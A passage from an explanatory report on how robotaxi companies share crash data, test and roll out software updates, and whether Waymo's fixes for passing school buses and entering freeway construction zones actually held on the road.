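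Aviation shares such lessons much more widely. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. It removes names from the reports and publishes them, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Other crews can therefore learn from near misses. When the aviation regulator finds a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it can order every airline that flies that type to make the same correction.

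Robotaxi companies couldn't copy all of this. Many airlines fly the same aircraft models, so one repair works for all of them, but Zoox cannot install a change made to Waymo's network. It could build its own test from a description or recording of the situation. The recording need not come from identical sensors, since Dash2Sim built its simulated roadworks from ordinary dashcam videos.

The companies have commercial reasons to keep such recordings private. Axios calls Waymo's years of driving data part of the company's biggest competitive advantage, and a rival that received its hardest cases would gain some of that advantage without collecting the data itself. A frank account of a failure could also help an injured person sue. Waymo does publish some difficult scenes of its own choosing for researchers.

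Tesla has objected even to reporting crashes. According to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which cites Reuters, the company believed the federal crash data could mislead consumers. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by then, but the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that it also had more cars with driver assistance than other companies and collected more crash data from them. Those differences are a better reason to publish mileage alongside the crashes than to withhold the crash data.

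### What companies must report in the United States

The crash data comes from a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025, with effect from 16 June of that year, according to NHTSA. It covers crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its braking contributes to a collision between two others. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the current requirements for driverless cars:

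| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car struck something | The 15th of the following month |
| A near miss or another failure without a crash | No report |

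The company has to report a crash as soon as it hears an allegation from any source, even if it has not confirmed the crash. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year from 67 companies that make or operate driverless systems. The agency publishes the reports every month, after removing personal details and information that companies claim as confidential.

The reporting rules for Level 2 cars are looser. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticised the 2025 amendment because a tow-away crash involving one of these cars no longer has to be reported unless it also meets another of the criteria for a serious crash.

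Several people and organisations asked NHTSA to change the order in 2026. The agency left it unchanged, saying that reports of near misses would add to companies' work and that mileage figures would change the order's purpose. NHTSA uses the order as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and can demand more details when it investigates. This is a reasonable compromise for finding defects, but it leaves out a lot that would be useful for fleet learning, because a car that drives past a worker's stop sign without hitting anything shows the same flaw as one that hits the worker.

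### Proposals to share more

NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Members of Congress have made several other proposals, most of which would add mileage to the reporting requirements but not the kind of recordings engineers need.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would create a national database of serious driverless crashes. Companies would report each crash's time, place, vehicles and injuries, and summarize what happened. For the first five years, they would also report their mileage every quarter. But the new system would replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order for driverless cars, and states could no longer require their own crash reports.

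Brooks (2026) testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that a draft of the bill would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already does and would let companies hide the details. Brooks also objected that the draft would not require reports of incidents without a crash, which could warn regulators before anyone was hurt.

The AV Safety Data Act would go a little further by requiring companies to report unplanned stoppages as well as injuries and mileage, according to Senator Markey's office. That would cover cars that freeze at a dead traffic light, but still not cars that make a mistake and keep driving.

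Progress in Congress has been slow. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a House committee voted 62 to 2 in May for a transport bill that would write NHTSA's reporting rules into law for driverless trucks and buses. The committee responsible for cars had not agreed on the SELF DRIVE Act by June. In July the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to include national data-sharing initiatives in the same transport legislation. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

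## Testing and releasing an update, and the errors updates introduce

Suppose engineers have retrained the driving network to recognise a stop sign in a road worker's hand. Before they send the new version to every car, they need to check that it stops for these signs. They also need to check that it still does everything else at least as well as before, which is by far the bigger job.

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing specialists at nine companies in six countries. Nearly all of them combine simulation, tests on real hardware and tests with whole vehicles. The order isn't fixed, and engineers often return to simulation when a later test reveals a problem.

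### From replay to rollout

Engineers can first run the new software on recordings of the original failure and of many other past events. This is quick, and it catches repairs that don't work or that bring back old faults. But the recordings contain only situations the fleet has already encountered, and the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the new software does.

Engineers can simulate variations of the scene to check whether the repair works at more than one set of roadworks. They can tilt the sign, put a truck in front of it or change day to night, and let the other road users react. They will still miss problems that the simulator doesn't reproduce correctly. Song and colleagues' interviewees mentioned shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour, and one warned that AI-generated dangerous scenes can be unrealistic. Another said that a network may behave differently after engineers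 shrink it to fit the car's computer, so some tests connect that computer to the simulator.

Closed-course tests stage situations with a real car and real people, such as someone holding a sign. They can reveal sensor faults and slow brakes, but only in the few situations that testers thought to include.

Supervised driving on public roads also tests an update in situations nobody planned. According to Waymo (2022), the company tested a new generation of its system in simulation and on closed courses, then drove it more than 2.7 million miles in San Francisco in 2021 with specialists behind the wheel. That is still fewer than the 3.9 million injury-free miles needed to show a human-level injury rate by Kalra and Paddock's method. And when a specialist takes over early, engineers can't see how the car would have handled the situation alone.

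In a staged rollout, the company gives the new version to a small part of the fleet first. An interviewee in Song and colleagues' study described release phases with mileage targets. If 5% of a fleet that drives 3.8 million miles a week gets the update, those cars cover 190,000 miles in the first week. If the update causes a new mistake once every 50,000 miles, the chance of seeing it at least once that week is 98%. If it causes one every 5 million miles, the chance is less than 4%. The company would then probably release the update to the whole fleet, which would make the mistake about three times every four weeks.

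The company keeps monitoring the cars after the release. If emergency stops or complaints increase, it can go back to the old version, which limits how often the new error is repeated but also brings back the flaw the update was meant to correct. A staged rollout has a similar drawback, because the 95% of cars still waiting for the update still have the flaw and continue to drive past road workers.

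Engineers also have to decide when to stop testing, and Song and colleagues found no accepted threshold. Companies decide by combining requirements, measurements and experience. Two interviewees said that shortages of time and equipment limit how much they can test, and teams sometimes release a system with known limitations.

### Tesla's withdrawn release of October 2021

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a safety-defect filing with NHTSA, describes a rollback in detail. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to customers who were testing Full Self-Driving. The next morning, the customers began to report false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason.

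Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By the evening engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction. They tested it overnight and started sending it out on Monday morning. According to Tesla's original filing, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars it listed had the correction by 29 October. In December Tesla amended the filing to list 11,728 cars and 39 customer reports, with no known crashes or injuries.

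The update had broken communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of them sleeps. The networks that process video then ran less consistently, and the software sometimes calculated false velocities for nearby vehicles. A simulator on an office computer would probably not have shown this, because it has no chip that sleeps and wakes.

Tesla was able to respond quickly because drivers noticed the fault at once. An update that made cars slightly more likely to miss a stop sign would have produced few reports, if any. A driverless taxi has no driver to report faults, and a faulty release can do harm for longer. This happened with Waymo's August 2025 release, which led its taxis to pass school buses illegally. The ability to change thousands of cars in a weekend would also be valuable to an attacker.

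### Why a better average can hide new mistakes

Tesla's fault was a conventional software bug. Retraining a network can also introduce errors when all the software works as intended, because training reduces the average error over all examples. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that this does not constrain the answer to any particular example.

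Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails in 80. The update may have fixed 20 failures and introduced none, or fixed 60 and introduced 40. The overall failure rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the new version fails in 40 scenes that the old one handled correctly.

Researchers call each of those 40 a negative flip, an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured how common negative flips are in networks that classify photographs. Two copies of the same network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points, were each right 78.3% of the time but differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore correct the answers for about 5.2% of the images and introduce errors on another 5.2%. Even replacing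 an old network with a far more accurate one changed about 3% of the answers from right to wrong.

A related problem is catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of old skills when a network trains on new data. Adjustments that help with the new examples can overwrite what the network learned before. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes this in vision-language models adapted for driving. The adaptation erodes the broad knowledge that made these models attractive for rare situations.

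### An experiment with driving software

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeated updates affect two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which receive the positions of surrounding objects rather than camera images. The researchers trained each planner on seven groups of real recorded drives in sequence, much as a company might when new recordings arrive. They used four training methods and varied the random seed and the order of the groups, which gave 12 final versions of each planner.

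Every version then drove 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. To pass, it had to make reasonable progress, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and cause no collisions. The table gives the results from the main series of updates.

| Training method | PlanTF (passed 32 at the start): broken / corrected | Diffusion Planner (passed 48 at the start): broken / corrected |
|---|---|---|
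| Retrain all parameters | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Freeze the old network and train small added modules | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Added modules, with stored examples from earlier groups | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Added modules, with limits on changes that affect earlier groups | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

Across the 12 PlanTF versions, the updates broke 146 scenarios (38% of the original successes) and corrected 56 (19% of the original failures). Freezing the old network did not prevent these losses, because the added modules can still change its output. Diffusion Planner's collapse, which left 28 scenarios broken, came almost entirely from one group of recordings, which happened to be the last. When that group came earlier, the next update undid most of the damage.

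The overall pass rate hid much of the change. A single PlanTF update changed the result, for better or worse, in more than a quarter of the scenarios outside the group the model was learning, but the pass rate across those scenarios fell by at most six percentage points. Some of these changes were due to chance, because two versions that differed only in their random seed also disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

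Li and colleagues also tried a test that takes less computation, comparing the planned path with the one a human driver took. It rated six of the 12 updated PlanTF versions better than the original, but all 12 scored worse than the original in the driving simulation. A company that approved updates on the path comparison alone would have released six inferior versions.

These were research planners, and the new recordings showed ordinary driving rather than situations chosen to fix a known failure. A robotaxi company would presumably discard a version that broke 28 of 48 scenarios. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often real updates cause regressions, but it is good evidence that more data can make a planner worse and that an average is a poor way to detect this.

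### Keeping what already worked

The simplest remedy in *ContinualDrive* was replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, in this case 512 from each completed group. Replay almost eliminated Diffusion Planner's losses in the small test, but on a larger set of 630 scenarios, the replay version still scored slightly below the original (0.820 against 0.851). Replay also cannot protect performance in situations that engineers have not stored.

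Yan and colleagues used a different method, focal distillation, which penalizes the new network during training when its output moves away from the old one's, with extra weight on examples the old network got right. The share of images that the old network classified correctly and the new one got wrong (negative flips) fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced negative flips further, to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many parameters, a heavy load for a car's computer.

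*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other methods that keep the old model running alongside the new one and, for each case, choose one model's answer or combine the two. These methods also take more computing, and they depend on making the right choice. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with updates that add new categories. Adding categories shrinks the margin between the right answer and the closest wrong one, so a slight change in the model can turn an answer that used to be safely correct into an error.

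Protecting old behaviour can make it harder for a planner to learn new behaviour. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared several ways of training a planner on its hardest cases. One method, which restricts changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, limited forgetting in general driving but left about 40% of the hard cases unsolved, more than any other method. The paper's own method adds specialised modules for hard cases and resulted in 41% fewer forgotten cases than full retraining.

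Knowing in advance which cases an update will break would help engineers test it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign in language models that works everywhere. If driving networks are similar, engineers can't safely test only a few suspicious cases.

An update can improve the network but make the car less safe. Suppose the old network makes 100 dangerous mistakes over some distance and a separate safety layer catches 98 of them. The new network makes only 50 over the same distance, but they are of a different kind, and the layer catches 45. The car now makes five uncorrected mistakes instead of two. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, therefore warn that nobody can estimate how well such a safety layer works without considering the particular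 vehicle.

### Whether old miles count for new software

Engineers disagree about how much the miles driven by an old version count as evidence that an updated one is reliable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the software version the claim is about, and that every new version get some road testing of its own. A record of steady improvement isn't enough, because the next version could be worse.

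In the December 2025 exchange with Ladkin, Koopman listed software updates first among the threats to the RAND calculation, writing, "Every (weekly?) software update potentially invalidates previous experience". Koopman writes elsewhere that new equipment and new service areas have the same effect.

Weekly updates would make it impossible to prove a low death rate statistically. At Waymo's pace, each version would drive about 3.8 million miles before being replaced, only 1.4% of the 275 million death-free miles required in the RAND calculation. A company could reach that total by freezing its software for 17 months, but it couldn't fix any known flaws in that time.

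The argument comes from aviation, where regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and a paper by Butler and Finelli both argued that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate this before an aircraft entered service. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

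In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye argued that old recordings cannot fully test new planning software, because other drivers react to what a car does. Each version would therefore need as many test miles as the last. They proposed formal rules for matters such as safe distances, which engineers could verify without driving those miles.

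The practical question is how much of the old evidence still applies after a particular change. Koopman's word "potentially" allows that some of it may. Taken literally, the strict view would make a company lose its whole record for correcting one wrong kerb on its map, even though it would have kept the record by leaving the mistake alone.

### Carrying confidence across an update

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to calculate this. The analyst states only the prior beliefs they can justify, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an analyst who starts out 90% confident that the cars are about 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe.

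Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, extend the method to an update. Their analyst must be able to say, with some confidence φ, that the new version is no less safe than the old one, however safe the old one really is. If the old version has driven a very long way without a failure, the lowest justifiable confidence in the new version after n failure-free miles is:

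confidence = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here p is the highest acceptable failure rate per mile, and ε is a lower rate that the analyst has some prior reason to think the cars achieve.

Suppose the company will accept one dangerous failure per 10 million miles and has reason to hope for one per 100 million. Before the test, the analyst is 90% confident that the update did no harm. After 8.3 million failure-free miles, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.92 and (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.44, so the analyst's confidence rises to 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. The last column of the table gives the results for an analyst who ignores the old version and starts with 50% confidence in the new one.

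| Failure-free miles on the new version | Confidence, using the old record | Confidence, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 3.8 million | 93% | 58% |
| 8.3 million | 95% | 68% |
| 32.7 million | 99.4% | 95% |

At Waymo's pace, the old record reduces the wait for 95% confidence from almost nine weeks to a little over two. But no number of old miles can raise the starting figure above 90%, because the remaining doubt is about the update. The theorem covers only one change, and the researchers leave a series of updates to future work. A company that releases weekly would replace this version before reaching 95%.

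The exact wording of the assumption affects how much confidence in the new version is justified. If the analyst can say only that systems built like the new one are usually no worse than systems built like the old one, more safe driving by the old version can eventually reduce that confidence. The analyst's doubt may lie entirely in the cases where the old version was extremely safe and the new one is not, and a very long safe record makes those cases more likely.

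Adding an independent emergency brake might satisfy the stronger assumption, since the new car should fail only where the old one did. Retraining a network is much harder to defend, because in *ContinualDrive* it broke many cases that had worked before. A company could instead rely on its record of past updates. If 60 similar updates had all proved harmless, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 does harm, but only if it would have noticed the harm. Bishop and colleagues think that repairs to learned systems might make the failure rate go up and down with no clear trend.

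Bishop and colleagues also use these methods to decide how quickly a fleet may grow. If the analyst began 92% confident that the design had no dangerous fault, the cars have a 95% chance of driving without a mishap for another five times the distance they have already driven safely. After one safe year, a fleet growing at a steady rate would cover that distance in about 17 months. A single mishap destroys this confidence, and the calculation holds only if the software stays the same. The method suits a vehicle in a mine better than a robotaxi, except perhaps in the robotaxi's first months.

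### Arguing from the development process

Another participant in the exchange with Ladkin pointed out that confidence in a system's safety after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence in it beforehand. A safety case is meant to justify that earlier confidence. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include how engineers searched for hazards, what they tested and how they will monitor the cars after release.

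*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, draws on Waymo's experience to describe the decision to release as an assessment of the remaining risk. At Waymo, a steering committee and a safety board review the evidence for each major release, and data from the road later shows whether their predictions were right. This lets the company decide on a release without waiting to accumulate 275 million miles of driving, but most of the evidence comes from Waymo, as do all the people who judge it.

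According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators have long accepted evidence that software makers followed strict development rules, and do not ask for statistical proof that aircraft software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good development practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. Its approach usually applies to systems backed up by other layers of protection, so each system can have a less extreme reliability target.

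Those industries mostly use conventional software, which engineers can check against a written specification. They can't check a learned system's recognition of road workers in the same way, because there is no complete specification of what a road worker looks like. Two of the people Song and colleagues interviewed said that established safety arguments are harder to apply to learned systems, and none of the interviewees reported a generally effective solution.

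## Whether fixes held: school buses and freeway construction zones

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a software update worked on the road, because they see neither the failure nor the repair. Two exceptions are Waymo updates meant to stop its cars from driving past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones. In both cases, people outside the company recorded similar failures after every car had the new software. Nobody has reported a collision in either case.

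### How an update made the cars pass school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign, is out, because children may be about to cross the road. Waymo had also designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. These aims can conflict, since a car that waits near a bus may be in its path.

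According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the conflict did not cause this behaviour until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car that had stopped or was slowing for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the lights were still flashing.

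The release therefore caused a regression, contrary to the assumption that a change breaks nothing else. Neither the old rule about not blocking buses nor the new predictions, which may have been better on average, looks dangerous on its own. A test of the predictions alone would probably have missed the error. A replay of old recordings could have missed it too, unless it included enough stopped buses and ran long enough for the car to set off again.

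The cars had usually noticed the bus, since they slowed down or stopped before driving on. The flooding case that led to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) was similar.

Waymo released the August software widely in mid-September. On 22 September, its own monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers found out why such events were becoming more common. A safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, on 30 October, and every car had it by 17 November.

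The whole process took eight weeks, the same delay as in the earlier example of repeats. More than five of those weeks passed before the committee decided, so sending software to the cars faster would have saved little time. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the flaw, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

### Violations after the hotfix

Waymo finished updating the 3,067 recalled driving systems on 17 November, so the repair should be judged from that date. News reports often treat the recall as the fix, but Waymo filed it on 10 December, and it changed nothing on the road.

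Austin has the best count of violations because its school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The camera company's staff pick out likely violations, and the district's police decide which ones to cite. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 violations the district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

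Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer took these incidents as proof that the updates weren't working. But the hotfix didn't reach every car until 17 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software.

The later violations are harder to explain. Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Another followed on 14 January, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading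 Student Passengers* (2026).

Waymo's cars committed about six school bus violations in the roughly six school weeks after the hotfix reached every car, compared with 19 in the 13 or so weeks before. The rate fell from about one and a half a week to one, but with counts this small, the difference could easily be chance. Waymo said in January that its cars had improved materially since the update. The company has far more data than one city's bus cameras provide, but its statement gave no figures.

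In early December Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, offered Waymo a parking lot and buses for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they collected data for four hours. Waymo said the aim was to record various light patterns and conditions. Hafezizadeh complained that two or three more violations followed the session.

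Those violations are weak evidence of whether the data was useful, because Waymo had hardly had time to use it. In January the company was still reviewing what it had learned, and new software would then have needed training, testing and release. The data from that day was also limited, because a network can learn from seven buses in a parking lot how the lights on different bus models look, but not how traffic behaves around a real bus stop.

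The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was solved. Waymo refused. A pause would have prevented most repeat incidents, whatever their cause, while engineers worked on the software.

### Comparing the fleet with one driver

Travis Pickford, an assistant chief in the school district's police, compared Waymo with human drivers on repeat violations. About 98% of people cited for passing a school bus in the autumn term did not receive another citation. Waymo had 24 violations by mid-January.

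This comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, whose fleet passes many more buses than any one person does. Education Week (2026) reports the company's estimate of thousands of school bus encounters a week. If 1,000 of them were in Austin, one violation a week would mean the cars behaved correctly in 99.9% of encounters there. The 98% figure is also weaker evidence of human learning than it seems, because even a driver who learned nothing from a citation would be unlikely to get caught twice in one term.

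But Pickford's comparison applies the fleet-learning claim as stated. If the whole fleet learns from one car's lesson, it is reasonable to judge the fleet as one driver, and the fleet kept making the same mistake.

Waymo said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That could be true even if the update did not remove the failure, because human drivers set a low standard. They pass Austin's stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district began working with the camera company. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo.

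The absence of collisions is only partly reassuring. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 Austin videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. On 19 December, a Waymo slowed but did not stop completely while an adult and a child were crossing in front of it. Waymo noted in the recall filing that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working as the cars passed the buses. But the law requires drivers to stop because a child can run out from behind a bus too late for anyone to brake.

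### One failure type or several

The hotfix may have removed the flaw that Waymo's engineers found. A camera on a bus records only that a car went past, and several flaws could make a car do that.

The clearest evidence of another cause comes from Atlanta. The city's school district counted six incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses from May to 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo wrote that the flaw covered by its recall appeared only with the August release. If both are right, something else caused the incidents before that release, and fixing the August flaw would not have prevented them.

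The Atlanta case that prompted the federal investigation is less clear. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) after media reports that a car had stopped and then steered around the front of a bus while students were getting off. This might have been a different error, or it might have been the August flaw, since a car that calculates it is in a bus's way could try to drive around the bus.

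Hafezizadeh said some cars in Austin did not stop at all before passing a school bus. The recall covers cars that were stopping or had stopped and then set off again. A car that never slows down has probably failed to recognise the bus or its signals, which would need a different fix. On 12 January, the car stopped but drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

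The citation counts also suggest more than one cause. Austin alone had issued 20 citations by 1 December, but nine days later Waymo linked only 12 to the flaw. The company's explanation left out at least eight Austin citations, though some may have been missing from its records or still under review.

This evidence points to at least two software flaws and one human error. The engineers seem to have found and repaired a real cause of the dangerous behaviour, but they did not find every cause. If the August flaw was the only one in the software, the repair was too narrow. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the cause of each later violation.

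### The federal query of November 2026

NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, on 6 November 2026. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will examine whether the hotfix was adequate and what caused later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

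The rate of incidents per mile could have fallen even if most of them came after the hotfix, because the cars have driven much further since then than they did with the flaw. The August software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the fleet was driving around 2 million miles a week. Roughly 35 school weeks passed between the hotfix and the query, and weekly mileage nearly doubled over that time. The cars therefore drove about six times as far in school weeks after the hotfix as they had with the flaw. If three-quarters of the incidents came after the hotfix, the rate per mile would still have halved.

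Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, a period of about 20 school weeks. At the rate of autumn 2025, Austin alone would have issued about 30 in that time. By the same reasoning as in the RAND calculation, no citations in 20 weeks means the true rate is probably below one every seven weeks, at 95% confidence. This is at least ten times lower than Austin's earlier rate, provided that the police are still looking for violations and issuing citations as they did before.

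The November hotfix probably helped a little, and something else probably helped much more by the spring. Waymo refers only to significant improvements in how the cars behave around school buses. New software, better remote assistance or routes that avoid bus stops could each have contributed. A company that keeps finding and repairing causes can evidently make progress, but this problem lasted at least four months longer than Waymo's announcement of a fix had suggested.

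### Thirteen entries into freeway roadworks

Freeway construction zones are dangerous because people work on foot beside fast traffic, often with only cones between them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents in spring 2026 in which the company's cars drove into such zones or into lanes that construction crews had closed.

The first six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo's safety committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. For planned work, the improvement could be as simple as giving the cars a list of closed ramps.

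On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area made a different mistake. They drove between the cones marking a closed lane beside them and into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Knowing about planned closures might help the software recognise construction zones, but it would not stop the software from treating another hazard as more important than a closed lane.

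One passenger, Elliot Slade, described such a drive in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Slade and his fiancée saw construction signs, flashing lights and police ahead as the car sped up. Police chased it through the construction zone before it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began sending out new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better and prioritize them over other hazards.

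It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. This is sensible because a lower speed can make a mistake less dangerous even when the software's classification is uncertain. It can't help when the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence.

Waymo acted more quickly to prevent repeats than it had in Austin. The committee met within a day of the worst events in both places, and its restrictions on freeway trips prevented most repeats while engineers worked. Updating the whole fleet took another six weeks after the Bay Area entries. Such a restriction was easier to make on freeways because the cars could still take passengers by other roads.

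### More entries after the June recall

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026), a summary of the company's next recall filing. The three cars on 9 November are probably the ones that drove into roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, though *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November.

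On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from operating or testing them on freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

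Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on the remedy and said that none of the closed-lane events had caused a collision or injury.

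It is hard to tell how much the June software helped. Waymo's cars entered construction zones 13 times in a little over five weeks that spring, even though freeway driving was restricted for part of that time. The new filing lists 11 entries in less than six weeks. The recall summary lists none between the return to freeways in late June and the end of September, but it may leave out earlier events. A fair comparison would need the number of freeway miles driven and preferably the number of closures the cars encountered.

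Growth probably explains part of the increase in the autumn. Waymo expanded across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026). More freeway driving means more chances to encounter roadworks, and new areas can expose old faults, as they did in the telephone switches. But the Burlingame entries were in the same region as those in May, and Waymo had been running robotaxis on California freeways for a year and knew that closed lanes there were a problem.

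A regression in a later release, like the one behind the school bus violations, could also explain why a cluster of failures followed a quiet summer. This is only a possibility, because no cause has been published for the autumn entries.

The assumption that a repair removes the whole failure type did not hold here. Waymo noticed the failures, and the June software reached the cars soon enough. But "driving into a construction zone" probably covers many types of failure, since crews close roads with signs, cones, barriers, parked trucks and police cars in many different arrangements. Waymo addressed the Phoenix ramps, then a broader set of lane closures, and the cars still mishandled some arrangements.

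The lack of collisions does not show that these mistakes are harmless. If the 24 entries in the two filings were independent and none caused a collision, the chance of a collision in each could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. Several happened on the same day, possibly at the same roadworks, so they provide less information than 24 independent events would.

### The police traffic break

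The DMV also cited an incident in early November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo tried to pass a traffic break. In a traffic break, police turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them, which gives crews a gap in traffic to clear debris or a crash. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

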